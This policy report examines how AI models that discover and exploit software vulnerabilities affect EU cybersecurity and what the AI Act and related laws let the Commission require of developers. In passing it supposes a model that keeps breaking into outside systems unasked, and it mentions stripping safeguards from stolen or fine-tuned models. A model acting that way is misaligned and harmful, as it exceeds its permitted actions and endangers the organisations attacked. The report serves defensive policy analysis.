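# How the European Union could guard against and respond to AI models that find and exploit software vulnerabilities

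## What can these AI models do, and who in the EU deals with it?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's makers did not intend, such as read private data or take control of a machine. Nearly all large programs contain some. For decades only a few specialists, working for defenders, criminals or states, could find the serious ones. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced an AI model that could do much of this work without human help, and the strongest models have improved a good deal since. Such systems are called frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models available or under development. The European Union has to deal with them through institutions and laws that mostly predate them and that split the job between Brussels and 27 national governments.

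### From flaw to installed patch

Suppose a small company in Ghent sells a file-transfer program. Hospitals, banks and town halls install it on their own servers to send each other documents too large for email. Before the program sends a file, it should check that the person requesting it is allowed to have it. Nine years ago a programmer rewrote part of the code, and nobody has noticed that the check has since failed to run for one rare kind of request. This flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed.

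Someone first has to discover a vulnerability. That used to mean an expert reading the code for days, or automated tools feeding the program odd inputs, and most software got little of either. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, published in April 2026 by CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cyber emergency team, blames decades of underinvestment in security for a large stock of flaws that nobody had found because looking for them was too expensive. AI models have made the search cheap because they can read code and reason about it much as a human researcher does. CERT-EU says they need minutes to hours to discover a vulnerability.

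To get into a hospital's files, an attacker who knows about the flaw also needs an exploit, a program or method that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. The research group Epoch AI treats finding flaws and developing exploits as separate abilities and points out that an attack needs both. The distinction matters for judging AI models because until early 2026 Anthropic's models were far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. That gap reassured defenders, but it has since closed.

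A criminal who finds the flaw keeps quiet and uses it. An honest finder tells the maker first and the public later, so that a repair can be ready, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Once the company in Ghent receives the report, it has to reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is. AI models can write such reports too, with mixed results. In April 2026, HackerOne, a platform that runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, suspended new submissions to one of its programmes. According to CERT-EU, AI-generated reports, some genuine and some worthless, had swamped the people who sort the reports and fix the flaws.

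If the report proves correct, the company writes a patch, a software update that repairs the vulnerability. AI models help with this, but people still have to check the work. CERT-EU used publicly available models to build a test system that drafts a repair for every flaw it confirms. The team warns that models sometimes report flaws that do not exist, or propose patches that create new ones. Even so, the volume of repairs has grown. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spoke in November of single updates that fix hundreds of vulnerabilities. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in one month.

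A patch protects only those who install it, and installation is the step that AI has changed least. A bad update can bring down a hospital's systems, so careful staff test updates first, roll them out in stages and keep a way to undo them. CERT-EU says this cycle typically takes 30 to 60 days in large organisations. During those weeks the hospital is in one respect worse off than before the patch was public, because attackers can now compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Software already automates that comparison, and AI models help write the resulting exploit, often within days.

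Attackers may not need to wait for the patch. In 2018 they took 63 days on average to exploit a newly disclosed vulnerability. Google's M-Trends 2026 report, which CERT-EU cites, puts the average at minus seven days, which means exploitation now typically begins before the patch is released. This average covers only vulnerabilities that were exploited, and most never are. For those that are, patching faster is no longer enough by itself. The hospital also needs ways to detect and limit attacks through flaws that have no patch yet, for instance by separating the file-transfer server from the rest of its network.

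### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, nearly all of them without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The maintainers have patched both.

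The set-up for all of this was simple. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving the model a program and its source code in an isolated environment, with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, formed guesses and ran the program to test them. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

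The larger change was in writing exploits. In an earlier Anthropic test, the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same test. Users also needed less skill. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete working exploit the next morning.

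The model's ability to do this came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and Anthropic had not trained it for this purpose. A developer who sets out to build a better programming assistant may well end up with a model that is also better at hacking, so a rule aimed only at models built for hacking would miss the models that matter most.

The count of "thousands" is hard to verify because Anthropic could describe only a small part of its findings. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. The model itself rated the severity of the findings, but professional reviewers checked 198 of the reports by hand and agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of cases, so the total is unlikely to be mostly false alarms. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also ran its own tests that month and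 called the model a step up over earlier ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The figure of under 1% dates from about a month into the work, and Carlini and colleagues attribute it partly to their own procedure, in which human experts check the most severe findings before anyone contacts the maker. It shows how quickly a model can find more flaws than people can confirm and repair, but not that makers were refusing to fix them.

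Anthropic held the model back mainly because of its ability to develop exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that, in internal testing, they were most worried by the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack. Anthropic therefore chose structured access, which means that only approved users can use a model or its most dangerous abilities, under set conditions. Eleven launch partners, all American and including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, received Mythos Preview for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits.

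The arrangement was meant to give defenders time to start securing the most important systems before other developers caught up and before similar abilities appeared in open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *Preparedness can't wait*, a brief for the European Policy Centre (Świeboda, 2026), notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought open models and Chinese developers might match Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. The six-month mark passed in October.

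By December 2026 the strongest models had gone much further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into the institute's hardest cyber range (a simulated network in which attacks can be tried without touching real systems) in every completed run, although nobody had planted a way in. OpenAI rates both models as "Critical", according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI defines this level as the ability either to find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal alone.

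### Who does what in the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive, detected what its spokesperson called an "AI-generated cybercampaign" against its own systems on 22 October 2026 and took several applications offline as a precaution, according to Cameron (2026), in *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*. The news outlet Politico reported that the attackers had used ARTEX, an AI hacking platform that anyone can obtain. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days, according to Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*.

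Politico reports that CERT-EU identified the tool. CERT-EU serves only the EU's institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. A hospital that runs the file-transfer program from Ghent can read CERT-EU's advice, but if someone breaks in, the hospital has to turn to its national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). Every member state has at least one CSIRT to help organisations in the country handle attacks. One in each state also acts as a go-between when the finder of a flaw and the maker of the software need help reaching each other.

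The member states hold most of the direct power over the organisations that attackers target. National authorities supervise hospitals, power companies and water suppliers, and national governments write the policies on how finders should disclose flaws. Under the EU treaties, national security also remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so each government decides whether an intelligence service that finds a zero-day should report it for repair or keep it for its own operations. The EU's cybersecurity bodies cannot make that choice for them. The US government makes this choice through a formal process, with a review board that meets monthly, as Świeboda describes.

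ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, coordinates between the national teams and Brussels. It issues guidance and runs shared services such as the European Union Vulnerability Database and the platform through which makers of digital products report exploited flaws. It does not police AI companies, though people outside the field sometimes assume it does.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. EU law classifies the most capable of these as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and their providers must assess and reduce large-scale dangers, including cyber attacks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines and, as a last resort, an order to withdraw a model from the market, according to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*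 (2026).

It is unclear whether the AI Office has the staff for this. In April 2026 it had about 140 staff, 36 of them in its safety unit, according to a coalition of safety groups that Świeboda cites. The Commission confirmed that Anthropic had not given the office full early access to Mythos Preview, at a time when about 40 other organisations had the model.

So one body can question a model's developer and other authorities can inspect the hospital, but none has authority over both. Much of what the EU might do about AI-driven attacks consists of passing information between them fast enough to be useful.

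### The laws

Five laws matter most. The European Commission treats them as the foundation for its response.

| Law | Whom it concerns | What it does here |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Developers of general-purpose AI models | The most capable models' providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including cyber misuse |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and hardware sold in the EU | Makers must design products securely and handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's life |
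| NIS2 Directive | Essential and important organisations in 18 critical sectors | They must manage cyber risks and limit the damage from incidents |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and other financial entities | They must meet similar duties written for the financial sector |
| Cyber Solidarity Act | Member states and EU bodies | It funds shared help in preparing for, detecting and responding to large incidents |

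In the example, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the company in Ghent, NIS2 covers the hospital, and DORA covers the bank. The AI Act covers the developer of the model that found the flaw, if that model is capable enough to be in the systemic-risk class. The Cyber Solidarity Act would apply if attackers used the flaw against many organisations at once. It set up the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms that member states can call on.

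Not all of this is in place yet. Makers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious security incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act since September 2026, but the rest of their duties apply only from 11 December 2027. NIS2 is a directive, so each member state has to transpose it into national law before it binds anyone. The deadline was October 2024, but in July 2026 the European Commission was still urging governments to transpose and implement the rules "as a matter of urgency".

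### The Action Plan

The Commission published its Action Plan on 7 July 2026, three months after the Mythos Preview announcement. The plan has three pillars. Under the first, the EU would learn to evaluate frontier models before release and help European defenders get access to them, with guidance on structured access (the Access Blueprint) due by the end of 2026. Under the second, it would prepare for attacks, above all through faster patching and support for the open-source software on which critical services depend. Under the third, it would build European AI for cybersecurity and eventually European frontier models, which the Commission expects to require hundreds of billions of euros in investment, only part of which public money can cover. The plan is a communication, a statement of policy without the force of law, so it creates no new obligations, and the Commission states that the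 Access Blueprint will add none for AI developers either. The plan sets out nine "key actions" for the Commission, ENISA and the member states, to which industry may contribute. Five of them are due in the last quarter of 2026, and the EU's own capacity for evaluating models is due in 2027.

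## Do the models help defenders or attackers more?

The evidence so far suggests that the models help defenders more than attackers when the defenders control their own code and can install repairs quickly. Against most other organisations, the models help attackers more, at least for now. The company behind the file-transfer program from Ghent could use a model to find the broken check and send every customer a repair, but if a criminal finds it first with the same model, the hospital may lose its patients' files. The EU cannot easily separate these uses, because a rule that keeps a model away from criminals will usually keep it away from some defenders too, and giving small hospitals and town halls access also gives more people the chance to misuse it. How strict the EU should be therefore depends partly on which side gains more from the same ability.

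### The arguments on each side

The company in Ghent has the program's source code, the text its programmers wrote, while criminals often have only the finished program, which is harder to read. The company can also run a model over each new version before release, when a flaw has harmed nobody and takes little work to fix. One repair then protects every customer who installs it, whereas an attacker still has to break into each hospital separately. CERT-EU concludes from this that the old stock of flaws should shrink, because each flaw that is fixed is gone for good.

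Companies that fix their own code also avoid much of the delay. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to customers fixing their own software instead of having to send reports to volunteers and wait.

Having the source code gives defenders only a limited advantage, though. Much of the software that critical services run on is open source, so attackers can read it too. Finished programs are also easier to analyse than they used to be. *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* (ENISA, 2026) notes that AI can speed up reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code.

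Attackers have a simpler task in several ways. They need only one flaw that works, while the company has to deal with all the serious ones. They can also tolerate more errors. Suppose a model lists a hundred flaws in the file-transfer program and 99 of them are imaginary. A criminal can try all hundred and lose only some computing time. The company's engineers have to investigate each one, repair the real one and make sure that the repair breaks nothing else. A criminal may not mind if an exploit crashes the server on the third attempt, but a hospital cannot accept a patch that crashes it. Attackers can also compare the patched program with the old one to locate the flaw that was repaired.

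ENISA adds that minor flaws have become harder to ignore. Engineers have long put off fixing low-risk flaws, which was reasonable when combining several into an attack took a skilled person days or weeks. Models can now do some of that combining, so engineers may have to fix flaws they could once have left alone.

The answer depends largely on how many flaws are left in a program, which nobody has measured well. If a program has ten serious flaws and both sides use similar models, they will probably find many of the same ones, so each repair is likely to remove a flaw that attackers could have used. If it has ten thousand, its developer can repair hundreds and attackers will use others. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.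 The repairs made Firefox users safer, but the result also means that a search with one model can miss many flaws that the next model could find.

### The exposure window

The race after a patch comes out can be put as a subtraction. Count both times from the day the company in Ghent publishes the patch:

*exposure window = days until the hospital installs the patch − days until an attacker has a working exploit*

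If the hospital takes 30 days to patch a flaw and the attacker takes one day to exploit it, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. If the attacker takes longer than the hospital, the hospital is never exposed. The figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | Hospital installs the patch | Attacker has an exploit | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker works by hand | Day 30 | Day 20 | 10 days |
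| Attacker uses AI | Day 30 | Day 1 | 29 days |
| Attacker uses AI, hospital patches quickly | Day 7 | Day 1 | 6 days |
| Exploit comes before the patch | Day 30 | Day −7 | 37 days |
| Exploit comes before the patch, hospital patches quickly | Day 7 | Day −7 | 14 days |

AI has mainly shortened the time attackers need to build an exploit, often to a matter of days. ENISA cites industry research in which attackers had an exploit within 15 minutes of a vulnerability's disclosure, though most are slower. If a hospital takes 30 days to install a patch and an attacker needs one day to build an exploit, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. An instant exploit would add only one more day, because most of the exposure comes from the time the hospital takes to patch.

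Installing patches is harder to speed up, because much of the delay comes from people deciding whether a change is safe. The boards that approve changes to an organisation's systems cannot meet and decide in the few minutes that a fast automated attack may leave them, a problem ENISA calls the "authority gap". ENISA thinks operators of critical services may have to let software install patches without waiting for approval, and accept that some updates will bring systems down. That risk is often worth taking for a web server, but much less so for a machine that keeps a patient alive.

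AI can help test patches, but it also increases their number. A company told ENISA that it had recorded about 80 vulnerabilities in the public catalogue in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began using tools built on frontier models, the number rose to about 500 a day. A customer cannot test that many patches by the old procedure.

The number of patches matters even if each period of exposure stays the same length. Suppose the hospital receives four patches for serious flaws each month, and each flaw leaves it exposed for 29 days. At any moment, an attacker could use about four flaws. With forty patches a month, that rises to about 39, and an attacker needs only one. Finding more flaws can therefore make the hospital less safe for a time, even though each patch improves the software.

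Fast patching cannot prevent attacks that begin before the patch is released. By Google's average, exploitation starts seven days before the patch, so a hospital that installs it within an hour of release has still been exposed for a week. Only the software's maker can shorten that week, by learning of the flaw and repairing it sooner. Until a patch is available, CERT-EU recommends shared services that filter traffic before it reaches a server, because their operators can block a newly discovered attack within hours, although this works only once somebody has noticed the attack.

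However, the average could be minus seven days even if most exploitation came after the patch. For example, if attackers exploited eight flaws five days after the patch and two flaws 55 days before it, the average would be minus seven days, although the patch came first in eight of the ten cases. The figure also predates the public announcement of Mythos Preview, so it cannot measure how the strongest models have affected the time between patch and exploitation. Earlier models and state-backed groups may both have contributed to the fall from 63 days in 2018. CERT-EU says such groups have long researched vulnerabilities on a scale that few defenders can match.

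CERT-EU's caseload suggests that ordinary patching still matters. In its Threat Landscape Report 2025, CERT-EU counted nine significant incidents at EU bodies. Attackers exploited vulnerabilities in seven of them, and two of those seven involved zero-days. The other five presumably involved flaws that already had a patch, so faster installation could have helped. Seven cases are too few for a general rule, but they are a reason to keep trying to shorten the time that hospitals and other organisations take to install patches.

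### What defenders have found

The largest body of evidence for defensive use comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. After the first month, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, of which 400 were high or critical. Its team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

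These are the partners' own counts, and Anthropic has published few details that would let others check them. It has published more about its separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly always from one of six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as both real and high or critical. Anthropic projects from this that the scan has found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities.

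That projection assumes that the unchecked reports are about as reliable as the checked ones, which may not be true if reviewers started with the most alarming. But even the 1,094 flaws they confirmed as serious are a large number, and they are in projects that much of the internet relies on. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. That flaw now has a patch, but five months into Glasswing, maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of the findings, according to the security company VulnCheck.

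In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier welcomes the discoveries but finds something "fishy" in data that Anthropic asks outsiders to take on trust. He also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Some evidence supports Schneier's second point. CERT-EU built its testing system from publicly available models before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The system runs several AI agents (programs that let a model take actions on its own), each specialising in a type of vulnerability. The agents get full access to a test copy of the target and decide for themselves what to try. They record what they learn in a shared knowledge base, so that one agent can build on another's discovery, and then try to exploit what they have found. CERT-EU says that the system consistently finds real, exploitable vulnerabilities in the kind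 of software that organisations use. The company AISLE's AI system discovered all 12 of the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL, one of the world's most closely examined encryption libraries, disclosed in January 2026.

So neither defenders nor attackers needed Mythos Preview to start searching for flaws. CERT-EU says any well-resourced adversary has the skills to build a similar system. If Schneier is right, withholding one model gave defenders less of a head start in finding flaws than Anthropic's announcement suggested. His objection does not apply to writing exploits, where Mythos Preview was far ahead of its predecessor.

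### What attackers have done

Laboratory tests leave little doubt that models can carry out attacks. CVE-Bench gives AI agents real, critical vulnerabilities to exploit in a test environment. The best agents first exploited 13% of them, and less than a year later OpenAI reported 90% for its GPT-5.3-Codex model. But in such tests the researchers choose the target, and usually nobody is trying to stop the attack. A criminal also has to pick a victim, get past its defences undetected and find a way to profit, so a 90% score does not mean that a model could successfully attack 90% of real organisations.

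Attacks in the field are much harder to count. For its *Threat Landscape 2026*, ENISA (2026) analysed 8,257 incidents that affected the EU in 2025. Of these, 51.3% were DDoS attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding and don't require a vulnerability. Activists launched many of the DDoS attacks, which mostly did little damage. Unauthorised access made up 39.5% of incidents. ENISA names the exploitation of vulnerabilities as a common way in for this category and gives its share as 60.4%. It also found that criminals, state-linked groups and disinformation campaigns continued to build AI into their work.

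According to *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026), the data come mainly from public sources. These probably overstate the share of easily noticed attacks, because activists who take down a ministry's website tend to announce it, while spies who read its email do not. The data also stop more than three months before the Mythos Preview announcement, so they show how attackers were getting in before the strongest models arrived.

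ENISA's newer assessment, the *2026 Report on the State of Cybersecurity in the Union*, which came out on 10 November and covers 2025 and 2026, rates the threat to the EU as "substantial". According to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026), this means that attackers may target organisations directly or reach them through recently discovered vulnerabilities, and that serious disruption of essential services is a realistic possibility. Member states' defences have improved over the same period, and they scored an average of 71.53 out of 100 on ENISA's index of cybersecurity maturity and resources.

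The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reports in *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı* that ENISA sees AI as strengthening both attack and defence, with newer models speeding up both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Kitson (2026), in *European cyber security watchdog*, reports that ENISA has found criminals using AI to write convincing phishing messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files, fake voices and video, build fraudulent websites, look for vulnerabilities and write malicious software. Many of these uses involve deceiving people, which criminals could do with AI well before 2026 and which software patches can't prevent.

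FunkSec, a criminal group with apparently limited technical skill, was briefly the most prolific ransomware group in the world, according to CERT-EU. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) The security firm Check Point Research concluded that AI had generated much of the group's attack software. This is good evidence that AI can stand in for skill, but not that criminals are using models to discover zero-days. The October 2026 attack on the European Commission comes closer to what the EU fears, because the attackers reportedly disrupted a large institution with an AI tool that anyone can get.

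States had less skill to gain from the models, since the most capable states already employed people who could find and exploit zero-days, but the models can still help them work faster and on a larger scale. Świeboda cites assessments by US Cyber Command and allied agencies that countries with active hacking programmes are investing heavily in AI tools. CERT-EU thinks the bigger change is that other attackers can now work as fast as states.

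All such evidence probably understates attackers' use of AI. A hospital that discovers an intrusion may recover the exploit but may not be able to tell from the code whether a person or a model wrote it. Defenders have good reason to publicise what they find. Comparing the thousands of discoveries from Glasswing with the handful of named attacks therefore does not show which side the models help more.

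### Who is safer in the long run?

Anthropic and CERT-EU both expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, after a dangerous period in which people find flaws faster than they can repair them. Anthropic has an interest in this view because it sells the models, but CERT-EU does not, so its agreement lends the view some support. The view is also plausible because fewer flaws would reach customers if makers scanned every version before release. Scanning is getting cheaper too, and CERT-EU estimates that each new generation of models cuts the cost of the same analysis to about a tenth.

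However, the models also let attackers find vulnerabilities more cheaply, and the Firefox results suggest that a stronger model can find more of them even after a search seems complete. Defenders can stay ahead only if software makers keep scanning with models at least as good as the attackers' and customers install the updates. Defenders also have little time. In July 2026, ENISA expected that open-weight models might reach a level similar to that of the current frontier models within nine to twelve months, between April and July 2027.

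Even if the forecast is right for software as a whole, it can be wrong for a particular hospital. A hospital may have a scanner that runs on an operating system its maker no longer supports. Flaws in that system will not be patched, so the window for attack never closes. Patches that protect newer versions of the system may even put the scanner at greater risk, because attackers can study them and check whether the old version has the same flaws.

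ENISA thinks such equipment can still be defended. A hospital can cut the scanner off from the internet, separate it from other systems, monitor it and plan its replacement. These measures take money and skilled staff, and many hospitals are short of both. ENISA's NIS360 assessment for 2026 compares each critical sector's importance with its ability to defend itself. CyberMaterial reports that seven sectors fall into the assessment's "risk zone", where importance exceeds that ability, including health, public administrations, drinking and waste water, railways and shipping. Banking and electricity are among the strongest sectors.

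Small firms may well have up-to-date software, but often nobody has the job of reading security notices, let alone running an AI model over the company's systems. ENISA expects larger organisations to speed up their patching first, while smaller ones struggle for lack of money, skills and attention to security. Small firms could move to cloud services, where the provider installs patches for all its customers at once. For many, that would shorten the exposure window from weeks to hours or days.

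Relying on a shared IT provider also means that one breach can affect many customers. Pogorelec recounts how a ransomware attack on one Swedish IT supplier affected around 200 municipalities and regional authorities. A provider that patches within a day is probably safer than 200 municipalities that each take a month, but a zero-day in the provider's systems could expose all of them at once.

The transition will therefore last much longer for some organisations than for others. A software company with its own security team may complete it within a year or two. A hospital may keep an expensive scanner for another decade. Delaying the release of a dangerous model by six months helps the hospital only if someone uses that time to isolate or replace the scanner.

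## What can the EU already require of the developers?

The AI Act requires developers who sell the most capable models in the EU to test them for dangerous cyber abilities, reduce the risks they find and guard the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand proof of compliance and fine companies that refuse. The law is much less clear about a model that a developer keeps to itself or shares only with chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April.

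### Which models the rules cover

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would reach the threshold in just under twelve days.

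The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer can argue that the model is not among the most capable after all. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so arguing does not delay them.

Computing power is only a rough guide to hacking ability. A threshold based on it covers large general models like Mythos Preview but could miss a smaller model, trained mainly on code, that is also good at finding vulnerabilities. The Commission can designate such a model as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise it.

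Recital 110 of the Act lists offensive cyber capabilities, including the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, among the possible systemic risks. A recital helps to interpret a law but creates no duties itself. The European Commission has taken the same view, however, and its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names "cyber offence" among the large-scale harms that developers have to address. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, sees little doubt that Mythos Preview would belong in the systemic-risk class.

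These duties mostly don't apply to people who adapt an existing model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a provider's duties only if their changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a model to specialise in hacking or to ignore its safeguards usually takes far less. Someone who turns a large model into an attack tool may be committing a crime, but the AI Office would normally have no authority over the modified model.

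### What developers have to do

For this class, Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate their models with standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model cause harm. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU from developing, selling or using the model. They must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

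A developer might test for cyber risk by giving its model a copy of the file-transfer program from Ghent and seeing whether the model finds the broken check and writes an exploit. Testers might then pose as security researchers and try to persuade the model to help them attack a real server. The Act does not specify how many such tests are enough or how much risk is acceptable.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides some of the detail, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess the risk of cyber offence and to define risk tiers, which are levels of danger described by what a model can measurably do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached so far. OpenAI's "Critical" rating is one such tier. According to CMS, signatories must finish a full assessment two weeks before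 they put a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable.

The signatory thus sets the limit and decides whether its model has exceeded it. The AI Office can challenge the reasoning, but no rule in the Code keeps a model off the market because it can, for example, break into a well-defended hospital's computer systems. A developer can release even a model in its highest tier if it concludes that its safeguards make the risk acceptable.

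GGI, a network of law and accounting firms, lists safeguards that fit the Code: releasing a model in stages, vetting users, monitoring for misuse, offering the model only through the developer's servers, and not publishing its parameters. Anthropic used much the same measures for Mythos Preview. If a criminal uses a model on the developer's servers to attack the hospital, the developer has a chance to notice the requests and close the account.

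All of this fails if someone steals the model's weights, or parameters. The thief can run the model on other machines, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. The Code therefore requires signatories to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and to protect the weights with measures such as encryption and strict limits on which employees can access them. The list of attackers must include insiders and non-state hackers. Signatories must judge which others to expect, and for a model that can find zero-days, they should include foreign intelligence services.

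Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's company X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to obey the Act but must show its compliance another way. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Meta's absence matters because its models, like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, were involved in hacking incidents this year, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

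### The Commission's powers

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's "first tool of choice" is to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. It uses its formal powers only when these talks are not enough. The table lists those powers from mildest to most severe.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Time limits |
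|---|---|---|
| Request for information | To check whether a developer complies, or when the Scientific Panel needs the information | The Commission sets a deadline in each request |
| Model evaluation | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | The Commission sets a deadline for access, but none applies to the evaluation itself |
| Required mitigation | When an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU | No fixed period, and talks may come first |
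| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Where "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed period, but an urgent interim order is possible |
| Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When a developer breaks the rules, or refuses information, access or a required measure | The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the findings, and the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine |

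The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. *Article 91*, as the Commission publishes it, requires a request to state its purpose and warn of the fines for misleading answers. A company that ignores the first request risks a fine for not answering only after the Commission sends a second, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

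Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult the European AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the Office to demand the source code, the weights and access to the machines that host the model, with as much access as the developer's own employees have. If some employees can use a version without safeguards, evaluators could ask for it too. They can also have the developer switch off its logging, so that the company cannot see which tests they run. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

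If the evaluation finds a risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. For a model with strong cyber abilities, the developer might have to vet users more strictly. Another option, suggested by Trinity College Dublin researcher Harshvardhan Pandit in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), is to keep a model off the internet until its developer has solved the safety problems. The developer can also propose its own remedy, which the Commission can make legally binding.

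On 11 September, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned this power in connection with specific incidents.

Withdrawal would be a poor defence against criminals, though. The company in Ghent would lose a tool for scanning its own code, while an attacker outside the EU could keep using the model against the hospital. Withdrawal makes more sense when the model itself is the danger, for instance because it keeps breaking into outside systems without being asked. The threat of withdrawal may also persuade a developer to repair weak safeguards.

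In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation lets it block a model temporarily if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. The Commission could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule.

Fines take the longest. The Commission has to send its preliminary findings, give the company access to the evidence and consider a reply of up to 50 pages. If the company goes to the EU's Court of Justice, the five-year limit is paused until the court decides. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Article 101 of the Act applies the same 3% ceiling to companies that refuse information or access, and CMS reads it that way too. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for these refusals, which appears to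 be a mistake.

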